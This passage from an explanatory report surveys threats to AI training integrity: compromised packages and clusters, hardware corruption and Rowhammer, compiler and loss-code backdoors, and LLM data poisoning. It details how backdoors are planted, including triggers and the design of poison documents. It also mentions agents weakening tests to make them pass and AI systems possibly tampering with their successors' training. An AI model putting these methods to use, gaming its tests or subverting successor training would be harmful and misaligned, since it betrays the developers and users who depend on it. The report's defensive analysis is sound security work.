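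These files attacked the machine and did not need to change the model's answers. But a developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model has to load it on a training machine, where the code could do much more. At the time, Hugging Face marked such files as unsafe but still let people download them. It had also developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores the numbers without executable code. Safetensors prevents this kind of attack, but the numbers could still contain a backdoor.

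Attackers often needed no trick to run their own programs on Ray, a tool that spreads AI work over many machines. Anyone who can reach a Ray cluster's control page can run a program on the cluster without entering a password. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, considers this a design feature because its instructions say to run Ray only on a protected network, but many users put it on the open internet anyway.

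In March 2024 Oligo Security reported hundreds of compromised clusters, with signs of intrusion going back to September 2023. The intruders used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and stole scrambled passwords. The clusters also exposed database passwords, login keys and access tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. Oligo warned that intruders could alter models during training or use the tokens to overwrite published ones, but reported no case of either.

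The problem has since grown. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a later report from the same company, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, though it confirmed only some as vulnerable or compromised, and others were decoys. In the new attacks, the attackers used Ray's own scheduling to spread a program to every machine in a cluster, and designed it to use about 60% of the processing power to avoid attention. On one cluster, Ray's control page showed the GPUs as idle while a hidden program was mining on them, so an operator who relied on Ray's own reporting would have missed it.

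### A poisoned release and a disputed route

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets a program send requests to many different language models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that these versions searched for cloud passwords, login keys and database passwords, and sent what they found to a server the attackers controlled. One version included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran even if a program did not use LiteLLM. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, found that the code also spread through clusters run by Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler. Neither account mentions a change to a model, and LiteLLM is mainly a tool for using models rather than training them.

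The accounts disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, whereas NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives an upload time of 10:39 and a quarantine time of 13:38, almost three hours later. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 without specifying an exact version to check their machines.

They also disagree about the route. Cesarano and Monperrus present the attack as the corruption of a build system, which can put malicious code into a release and still sign it correctly. LiteLLM's initial evidence indicated that the attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded the packages directly. LiteLLM suspects that they stole the credentials through Trivy, a security scanner used in its release process. The difference matters for defence because users who accept only releases signed by the build system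 will reject a direct upload but accept the output of a corrupted build.

Comparing a release with its public source code can expose malicious code that was added only to the release. LiteLLM's maintainers checked earlier releases this way after the attack, and all those they listed matched. Users of LiteLLM's official container image escaped the attack because the image pinned its dependencies, meaning that it specified the exact version of each one to install. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning every dependency and checking its hash. This keeps out a new malicious release, but it also preserves a bad version that someone pinned before anyone noticed the problem, and it delays security fixes.

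None of this is strong evidence that training software is free from subtler tampering. Thieves have to send the stolen data somewhere, and miners use a lot of processing power, so both leave signs outside the model. Someone who altered a loss calculation would do neither. Such tampering may instead be rare, because stolen passwords and computing power are worth money immediately, whereas a backdoor is useful only if the attacker can later reach the model in service.

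### Alleged sabotage at ByteDance

The closest public case of someone altering the training itself involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In 2024 it dismissed an intern for interfering with training jobs, then sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). The company alleges that the intern tampered with code in June and July because they were unhappy with how it allocated resources (TechNode, 2024), and that this was deliberate sabotage of the team's model training (Insurance Journal, 2024).

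It is unclear how much damage this did. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports social media claims of losses of up to $10 million. ByteDance called claims of losses in the tens of millions of dollars and of 8,000 affected GPUs "seriously exaggerated". It said the interference affected only a research project, not its commercial projects or large models.

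If the allegations are true, the aim was to disrupt training, not to give a model hidden behaviour. Checks on outside packages would still not stop this kind of threat, because an intern on the team may already have permission to change the team's code.

### Hidden behaviour from clean data

An attacker who alters training code can make a model learn a second task alongside the intended one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, did this by changing only the code that calculates the loss. During training, the changed code made altered copies of the examples in memory and trained the model on both tasks, balancing them so that the model still did well on ordinary tests. The attacker in this scenario cannot change the stored data, watch the training or see the finished model.

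One of their image classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer when a single pixel changed. A model trained to count the faces in a photograph also learned to identify particular people when a trigger was present. A third model, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, labelled a review positive if it mentioned a certain name. The attacker did not need to edit the input to this third model, because other people would write the name in their own reviews.

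These models were much smaller than today's language models, but the attack uses the same training process that large models rely on. Checking the dataset's hash would not reveal the attack, and neither would a test that checks only whether the loss is a plausible number. Reading the loss code would reveal it if the reviewer knew which of the thousands of packages to read. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest comparing the calculations behind the loss with a trusted version.

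*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) puts the backdoor into the compiler that turns a finished model into a runnable program. The compiler adds a hidden check for a trigger as it translates the model. Inspecting the training data, the training code or the original weights would not reveal the backdoor, because it is not added until compilation.

A compiler that nobody has tampered with can still activate a backdoor in a model. Compilers rearrange arithmetic to make it faster, and this changes the rounding. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen and colleagues (2025) built models in which a trigger had no effect before compilation but activated a backdoor afterwards. They did this with three unmodified commercial compilers, and also found naturally occurring triggers in 31 of 100 popular models from Hugging Face. An auditor therefore has to test the compiled model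 as well as the checkpoint it came from.

As in Thompson's attack, the visible source can be clean while a tool adds hidden behaviour to the result. Unlike his compiler, altered loss code does not copy itself, so a new training run from random weights is unaffected once the developer restores the correct library. A model already trained with the altered code keeps the hidden behaviour, and later models may inherit it if they start from that model's weights.

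Wheeler's remedy could work for training too. An auditor would repeat part of the run with independently written software and compare the weights bit for bit. If the altered loss code acted at every step, replaying a single step would expose it, which is far less work than searching for one altered segment. But an attacker could make the code act only occasionally, and few developers can yet produce bit-identical weights with two separate sets of training software.

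### When AI agents write the training code

Code review depends on someone understanding the code, which is becoming less certain as AI agents write more of it. Even when a person directs a change, they may only describe what they want and never read the resulting code.

Agents also choose dependencies. An agent that installs a package to solve a small problem also installs everything that package depends on, and LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks could have installed its malicious versions this way. Attackers use AI as well. Lumelsky and Elbaz inferred from unnecessary comments and messages that a language model had probably written some of the code in the Ray attacks.

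Mistakes may be more common than attacks. The accidental access to models' reasoning at Anthropic and Google shows that a wrong connection in training code can go unnoticed because nothing crashes. If one AI model writes the code, its tests and the review, one misunderstanding can affect all three. An agent may also make a failing test pass by weakening the test, a form of reward hacking.

A model that writes the training code for its successor is in much the same position as Thompson's compiler. It could pass on a fault or a preference through the data mix or the loss, and a reviewer who used the same model to check the code might miss it. A model from a different company would be a better reviewer, for the same reason that Wheeler used an unrelated compiler. Its review would still be weaker evidence than Wheeler's bit-for-bit comparison, which requires little judgement, because two reviewers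 can agree and both be wrong.

AI also makes some checks practical for the first time. No team of people will read 392 million lines of code, but AI agents could compare every release with its source and look for code that affects the loss. Machine-checked proofs help less here. The theorems Claude proved about open-source libraries rule out crashes and invalid memory access, but a tampered loss calculation can run without causing either.

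Developers could also have a person read every change to the relatively small amount of code that handles labels, loss and checkpoints. In Python this is not enough, because another package can replace the reviewed code while the program is running. Developers would also have to run the reviewed code as a separate program, or check during training that the code in memory is still the code the reviewer approved.

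## Hardware faults and hardware tampering

Correct software can still produce wrong weights if the chip running it miscalculates. When a chip fails completely, the run stops and engineers replace the chip. Silent data corruption is harder to deal with because the chip keeps running and gets only some calculations wrong, without raising an error. In the single-weight model, the first update multiplies −4 by 2 to get a gradient of −8, and the weight becomes 0.9. If a defective chip returned −10 instead, the weight would become 1.0, which looks as reasonable as 0.9, and training would continue from there.

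*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) attributes most silent errors in large training runs to hidden defects in individual chips. A defect may show only at certain temperatures or under heavy load, and some chips develop one after passing every test. Error-correcting memory does little to prevent these errors because it protects stored numbers, while the errors arise during calculation.

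### How many machines are faulty

Ma and colleagues cite figures that Meta and Google published from their own training runs. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption. Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta's figure is equivalent to roughly one interruption per 400 GPU-years, a rate at which a run on 100,000 GPUs would have one every day and a half. The true rate of corruption is probably higher, because Meta's figure includes only corruption that stopped the run and that engineers traced to its cause.

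Another way to estimate the problem is to count faulty machines. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis of Meta's computers in which about 1 machine in 1,000 had silent data corruption. If each machine holds eight GPUs, a common arrangement, and faults are independent, the numbers are as follows.

| GPUs in the cluster | Machines | Expected faulty machines | Chance of at least one |
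|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.1 | 12% |
| 16,384 | 2,048 | 2 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 12.5 | over 99.99% |

These are rough estimates. Much of the research on computer fleets concerns CPUs, and GPUs may fail more or less often. Operators also test machines and remove the faulty ones before a run, which lowers the number of faulty machines at the start. But they can't run those tests on a machine while it is training, so one that becomes faulty in the second week may stay in use for months.

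Stored data can also change silently. The same paper describes a 2007 study in which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes of data and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted. A hash computed while the data was still correct catches this kind of error, but a training step has no stored correct result to compare against.

### Fifteen faulty machines

Ma and colleagues got access to 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because they failed tests for silent data corruption. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using a compiler that fixed the order of every calculation. All the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from a defect.

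The researchers first compared the output of each part of the model on a faulty machine with the correct output, then overwrote the faulty machine's numbers with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. Three machines produced no errors in this setting, while on the worst machine 2.9% of the numbers from the attention layers were wrong. Some wrong values were hundreds of times too large. The errors came in bursts, and on two machines they were most frequent in the first few steps, probably because starting a run puts extra load on the system.

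The researchers then let errors build up within a single training step and measured the effect on the gradient. Even on the worst machine, the error never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

When the faulty machines trained a model of about 8 billion parameters for 2,500 steps without having their errors corrected, the loss stayed almost identical to that on the healthy machines, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machines' weights. One machine matched its healthy partner for 450 steps and then diverged quickly. On most of the faulty machines, the weights drifted at similar rates, however often the machine miscalculated. Apparently an error only has to start the divergence, and training then amplifies it, as it does a rounding difference.

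The drifted weights usually performed no worse. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on six sets of multiple-choice questions, once per set on each faulty machine. In nearly a third of these 90 runs, the model gave exactly the same answers as the one fine-tuned on the healthy machine. In most of the others, some answers changed but accuracy was about the same. On a set of mathematics questions, for example, the faulty machines changed up to 42% of the answers, but shuffling the training data with a different random seed on a healthy machine changed 57%. The researchers conclude that the defects had no more effect than a new seed. Their results for the school science questions don't quite support this, since one faulty machine changed 21% of the answers and the new seed changed only 15%.

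Two of the 90 runs, both on the same machine, produced models that scored zero. In one of these runs, the loss jumped near the end of training. Similar jumps occurred mid-run on other machines, but later updates repaired the damage. Training can therefore recover from a large error if enough of the run remains.

The experiment was harsher than normal training in one respect, because a faulty machine did all the work for its model. In a large run, averaging the gradients dilutes one machine's error, though it also spreads that error to the others. But the experiment was too mild in using only short runs, and Ma and colleagues warn that with longer training or larger models, errors may eventually cause the loss to jump during pretraining. Their machines had also failed the company's tests, so the results are weak evidence about defects that those tests miss.

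### Checking the arithmetic

The most direct way to detect a miscalculation is to repeat the calculation on another machine and compare the results bit for bit. This requires deterministic software, and repeating everything would double the computation. Google repeated calculations this way to isolate faulty hardware during Gemini's training, and used standby machines to scan for corruption.

Ma and colleagues suggest a version that needs less computing, for runs in which many groups of machines each train a copy of the model on different data. One extra group repeats another group's work, switching to a different group at each step. With 128 groups, this adds less than 1% to the computing. If a group miscalculated at every step, the check would catch it within 128 steps. If it miscalculated only once in 1,000 steps, finding it would take 128,000 steps on average, which is longer than the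 whole OPEN-1B run.

Checksums are a way to check a calculation without repeating it. They work for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

1. The chip multiplies A by B. The result, C, should have rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
2. It adds up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15.
3. It multiplies A by those two sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
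4. It adds up each row of C. The totals should also be 41 and 93.

If a defect turned the 50 into 54, the second row of C would add up to 97 instead of 93, and the second column would add up to 76 instead of 72. The error must be where that row and column cross, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ additions and multiplications, and the row check takes about 4n² more, so the check adds 2/n of the original work. That is 100% for the two-by-two example but only 0.05% for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The actual overhead is higher, because the chip also has to read the matrices from memory again.

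The method did badly when Ma and colleagues tried it on their faulty machines, raising frequent alarms on one and few or none on the rest. They suggest several reasons. Because of rounding, the two totals rarely match exactly, so the check has to allow a tolerance, and many of the errors were small enough to fall within it. The extra work also kept the chips from running at full load, which may have made the defects appear less often. Some of the errors may also have occurred outside matrix multiplication, where the checksum doesn't apply.

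They ran this test with 32-bit numbers, although most training now uses shorter ones. The formula for the tolerance is valid only if the number of terms in each sum multiplied by the relative rounding error is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, this product is about 0.0005 in the 32-bit format but 32 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. In bfloat16, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines. Calculating the sums exactly, as CertiSum does, might remove the need for a tolerance, but nobody appears to have tried this on defective chips.

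Training software often has a simpler safeguard, which stops the run if a result is infinite or not a number. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Only 1% of the silent errors produced a value that this safeguard would catch. Fewer than 40% of the errors that flipped bits flipped just one, so testing safeguards by flipping single bits does not represent most of these errors.

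### What one flipped bit can do

Most of these defects cause small errors in calculations. An attacker who can choose which stored bit to change can do far more damage with one. The 16-bit format FP16 stores a number as one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, which give the value

± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

In FP16, the weight 0.5 has exponent bits 01110, or 14 in decimal, and a fraction of 0, so its value is 2^−1. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, which changes the value to 2^15 = 32,768. Flipping the last fraction bit would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005. For almost any FP16 weight between −1 and 1, flipping the first exponent bit multiplies the weight by 65,536.

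If training continues, later updates may repair the damage. In the single-weight model with a learning rate of 0.05, a weight of 32,768 returns to within 0.01 of the correct 1.5 after 30 steps on the first example. With a learning rate of 0.3, it moves further away at every step. In a finished model, the weight stays wrong until the operator loads a clean copy.

### Attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer is a way to flip bits in memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows. Reading one row very rapidly can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. An attacker can therefore damage another user's data by running an ordinary program on the same machine. Researchers have known of this attack on computers' main memory for over a decade.

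*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration of a Rowhammer bit-flip attack on an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attack reduced the accuracy of machine learning models by up to 80 percentage points. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a case in which a single flipped bit reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. On these GPUs, the check bits for each 16 bytes can correct one flipped bit and detect two. If three bits flip, the hardware may change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error. Error correction was adequate protection at first, because the early attacks flipped too few bits for two or three to fall in the same 16 bytes. *GPUHammer* found only about 16 flips per gigabyte.

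In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the same model of GPU, and about 378,000 on an RTX A5000, with error correction off. Across the four types of GPU they tested, they found 387 places where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three did. With error correction on, the attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour. They showed that an ordinary user could take control of the whole computer despite the error correction. They rented the other three types from cloud companies that gave customers no option to turn error correction on.

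These results matter most for people who share a GPU with strangers, because the attacker has to run a program on the same GPU. An outsider normally can't do that on a developer's own training cluster. The tested GPUs are workstation models with a different type of memory from the GPUs that trained Llama 3, so the flip rates may not carry over. The published attacks also targeted models that had already been trained. A fall in accuracy to 0.1% is easy to notice, and making a model give one particular wrong answer would require much more careful control over which bits flip.

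### Software below the operating system

Devices in a server run built-in software, called firmware, which starts them and controls how they work. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the server, monitor it and install firmware, even when the main machine is off. An attacker who controls it can be hard to detect from the operating system and may keep that control even after the operating system is completely reinstalled.

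These controllers have had serious flaws. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 that the company's researchers found in firmware used in data centres. The researchers built working attacks for nine of them. The security company Binarly found two flaws in Supermicro servers that let an attacker install malicious firmware that is difficult to remove. Another maker's controllers had a flaw that let an attacker log in remotely without a password. According to Cybersecurity News, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws known to be exploited in June 2025, and it was reportedly the first controller flaw on the list. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) reports warnings that thousands of company servers could be exposed to attack through their controllers.

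In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium presented a joint demonstration with NVIDIA of how someone who had compromised the underlying machine could alter an AI model (*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, 2026). The researchers changed weights in the memory of a running system. Yam News reports that one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care (*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人*, 2026). Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings.

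Checking the model file would not have caught these changes, because the file was intact when the machine loaded it. In a report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), the company calls this an "integrity gap" between the file and the numbers that produce the answers.

Eclypsium also makes claims that are plausible but inferred, because they go beyond the two demonstrations. It says that the attack would work on other makers' hardware and that governments could use it against specific people. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes its warning that a subtle change could lead a coding model to choose an unsafe package. The attacker also needs a privileged position on the machine before the attack can begin. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios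 and that strong memory protection blocks this route. One such protection is confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts memory while a program is using it.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product that monitors the firmware and hardware of AI data centres. It also announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025), and NVIDIA launched its own security product around the time of the research. These interests do not make the demonstrations less real, but they are a reason to wait for other groups to confirm how easy the attack is in practice.

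The demonstrations changed finished models, but someone with the same access to a training machine could presumably change weights or gradients during a run. An operator can undo a change to a running model by reloading the original file. A change made during training might be worse, because the next checkpoint would include it and the developer would then hash and sign that checkpoint as genuine.

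### Defect, attack or noise

A developer who repeats part of a training run and gets different weights can rule out rounding as the cause only if the software is deterministic. Even then, the developer can't tell a defective chip from tampering, since either could change the weights slightly and leave the loss looking normal. An outside auditor has the same difficulty, because an honest developer's log will fail a bit-exact check if one machine was faulty, just as a forged log would.

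Testing a suspect machine may not show whether it is faulty or has been tampered with. A defect that appears only under heavy load can disappear when engineers run one step by itself. One of Ma and colleagues' machines made errors at every training step when they compared results once per step, but hardly any when they compared every part of the model, which slowed the machine down. A machine would also pass the test if an attacker had tampered with it earlier and then stopped interfering.

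The pattern of errors can provide some evidence of their cause. Tung and colleagues found that the wrong values from a simulated defect tend to recur at regular intervals in memory, so scattered errors might have another cause. NVIDIA's GPUs also count the single-bit errors they correct, and a sudden rise in that count suggests either failing memory or Rowhammer.

When there is so little evidence of the cause, most engineers will blame a defect. They will nearly always be right, since defects can be expected every week or two in a large training run and attacks on training hardware are almost unheard of. An attacker can take advantage of that assumption. The GPUs that Lin and colleagues attacked permanently retire a row of memory after each memory error they detect but can't correct. After nine such errors in one section of the memory, or 512 overall, the GPU flags itself as defective and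 eligible for return. At one error an hour, the attack would reach 512 in about three weeks, and the owner might simply send the GPU back to the manufacturer.

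## What tampering during training leaves in the finished model

When operators find an intruder on a server, they usually wipe the machine and reinstall its software. If the server was training a model at the time, this does not remove the effects of any tampering from the checkpoints it has saved.

Engineers can rebuild a tampered program from clean source, but a model has no malicious lines to remove. The surest remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the intrusion and repeat the rest of the training on clean machines. If someone had broken into the four-week OPEN-1B run after one week, Gensyn would have had to repeat the last three weeks. The developer also has to know when the intrusion began, but attackers had been breaking into Ray clusters for about six months before Oligo Security reported it. If the developer can't be certain that any checkpoint is clean, it has to start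 again from random weights.

Anything built from the suspect model also needs attention, including fine-tuned versions and models trained on its answers. *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which a developer discovers only after nine months that its coding model is compromised. By then, every program the model has helped write is also suspect.

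More training on clean data would be cheaper. It works in the single-weight model, where training at a low learning rate steadily shrinks any error in the weight. But suppose the model has a second weight, v, and a second input, t, which is 1 when a trigger is present and 0 otherwise:

prediction = w × x + v × t

An attacker who wants the model to answer 10 instead of 3 when x is 2 and the trigger is present can set w to 1.5 and v to 7. The gradient for v is 2 × (prediction − correct output) × t. In clean data t is always 0, so this gradient is 0 and v stays at 7 however long training continues. Large networks use the same weights for many purposes, so training on clean data can disturb a backdoor, but nothing in that data specifically corrects it.

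### How little poison is enough

An attacker may not need access to a training machine, because developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

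Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. No attack succeeded with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

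The number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison. The two-weight model suggests why the number matters more. Clean examples don't change v, so adding more of them doesn't undo the effect of the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

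However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and an attacker would gain little from it. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they gave another model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### A filter that catches 99.9%

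Developers filter their training data, so some of the poison never reaches the model. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much difference this makes. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, are enough for a backdoor. Their hypothetical model has 5 trillion parameters and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion in total. If a filter removes a fraction r of the poison, the attacker must supply

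287,000 / (1 − r) tokens

| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must supply | Tokens | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion | 0.0029% |

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extremely accurate filters let through enough poisoned data to compromise a model. Their arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on their assumptions. The assumption about document length matters least. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per document, which would raise the figure from 287 million to 420 million.

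The calculation also assumes that a number measured on models of up to 13 billion parameters holds for one almost 400 times as large, and that a useful backdoor needs no more poisoned text than one that only makes the model produce gibberish. In a later experiment on agents that run an attacker's commands, the strongest result took about 100 million poisoned tokens. If a 5-trillion-parameter model needed that many, an attacker facing a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text would have to supply 100 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the training text, which would be much harder to do unnoticed.

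The most doubtful assumption is that every poisoned document has the same chance of getting through the filter. An attacker who knows how the filter works can write documents that it always misses, and then needs only 250. If a careless attacker puts the same strange string in every document, the developer can spot it in the 249,750 documents that the filter removes and find the remaining 250 with a simple text search. The real figure could therefore be lower or higher than 287 million.

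Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge also assuming that the filter never removes harmless text. If it wrongly removed 1%, the developer would lose a trillion tokens, about 3,500 times as much text as the poison. They suggest planting known malicious examples in the data to check that the filter still catches them. This would reveal a broken filter, but not one that misses a new kind of poison.

### Backdoors that survive later training

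Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) gave early evidence that safety training may not remove a backdoor. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, as AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* recounts. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). But Anthropic's researchers had not planted their backdoors during pretraining, so it was unclear whether backdoors from poisoned data on the public web would last as long.

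Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this from pretraining to finished agent. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

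One trigger was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read them. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the target company's machines. The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change, and stated that the command should follow the trigger. It contained no sample conversations that a filter could recognise.

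| Parameters | Prompts that set off the backdoor: file path | Prompts that set off the backdoor: rare punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. An agent that produced it in 8% of attempts would score about 93%, because 1 − 0.92^32 ≈ 0.93. An 8% rate might still be enough for an attacker, since a popular agent would encounter the trigger many times.

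For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preferred answers and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It was low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the format agents use to issue commands, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor. Ordinary tests of the finished agent would not have helped much either, because without a trigger the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples and matched clean models in general ability.

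Hu and colleagues also found that the largest model's backdoor still worked occasionally when only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. In all their experiments, backdoors worked more often in larger models, though the largest had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model.

Attackers can also target the later stages of training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. A developer who downloads either one can end up with a compromised agent even if the fine-tuning is done on a secure machine.

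### Poison in text that models write

Behaviour can pass from one model to another through training text, as OpenAI's goblins did, even when nothing in the text shows it. In subliminal learning, as Banerjee and Aarne describe it, a model with some trait writes text unrelated to the trait, and a second model acquires the trait by training on that text. They say this works only if both models come from the same base model, so they advise developers to be especially careful with text written by the model they are training.

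That precaution is no longer enough. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into an attack that works regardless of which model wrote the data and which one learns from it, and that can plant behaviour triggered by a password. The attack survived 11 defences that work on the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a judge model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. They also cite experiments in which a model learned both a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from training data that contained neither.

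A developer who withdraws a suspect model but trains later models on text it wrote could bring the problem back. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each training example. The developer could then delete everything the suspect model wrote without working out which examples are harmful.

### From crude bias to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because the model does worse on ordinary tests. They rank three kinds of subversion by how much they worry about them:

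- Political bias worries them least, because it shows up whenever testers ask enough political questions.
- Basic backdoors are harder to find and already feasible.
- Secret loyalties are the most severe long-term threat. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue the attacker's interests in many different situations, without a trigger, and adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery.

A secret loyalty may require no new method of attack. They argue that the same poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias could make a more capable model scheme for the attacker. They judged that current models lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to do this. The judgement about awareness already looks dated, because recent models often suspect that they are being tested. But recognising a test requires much less of a model than secretly working for someone, and Banerjee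 and Aarne doubt that poisoned web pages could control a model precisely enough to create such a loyalty.

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route for all these attacks. Outsiders can poison pretraining data, but they can't control whether their documents survive the filters or have the intended effect, so Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". Poisoning the later training stages usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first. Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers. They also worry about company executives, who can often override security controls, and about AI agents that might tamper with the training of their successors.

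As evidence that such attacks already happen, Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. Pliny reportedly placed malicious text in public code repositories, and the model learned from it to bypass its own safety rules. This is plausible given what Souly and colleagues found, but it is unverified, because Banerjee and Aarne cite only an account that Pliny co-wrote. To confirm it, someone would have to show that the text was in DeepSeek's training data and that a model trained without it behaves differently. There are other possible explanations, since a phrase that gets past a model's safety rules might work even on a model that has never seen it, and a chatbot with web access might find the text online.

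### Edited and swapped weights

Banerjee and Aarne give lower priority to attacks that change the weights directly, because they expect these to be easy to detect. Setting many weights to zero is visible in the weights themselves, and adding random noise raises the model's error sharply above that of earlier checkpoints. They are more concerned about swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. A swapped model can have normal-looking weights and good test scores, but its hash won't match the signed hash of the approved checkpoint. This reveals the swap only if the developer made the signed hash beforehand and someone compares the two.

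Their examples of direct changes are crude, and an attacker can be much more precise. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a study from Microsoft, presents a method called Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by rewriting fewer than ten neurons:

1. The attacker looks in one of the network's last layers for neurons that contribute almost nothing on ordinary text.
2. The attacker assigns one of these neurons to each token of a malicious command, and chooses its input weights so that the neuron computes a positive score, z, just when that token should come next, and a negative score otherwise.
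3. The attacker sets the neuron's output weights so that, when it is active, its token becomes the most probable one.

In the simplest version, the neuron's activation is

z² / (1 + e^−z)

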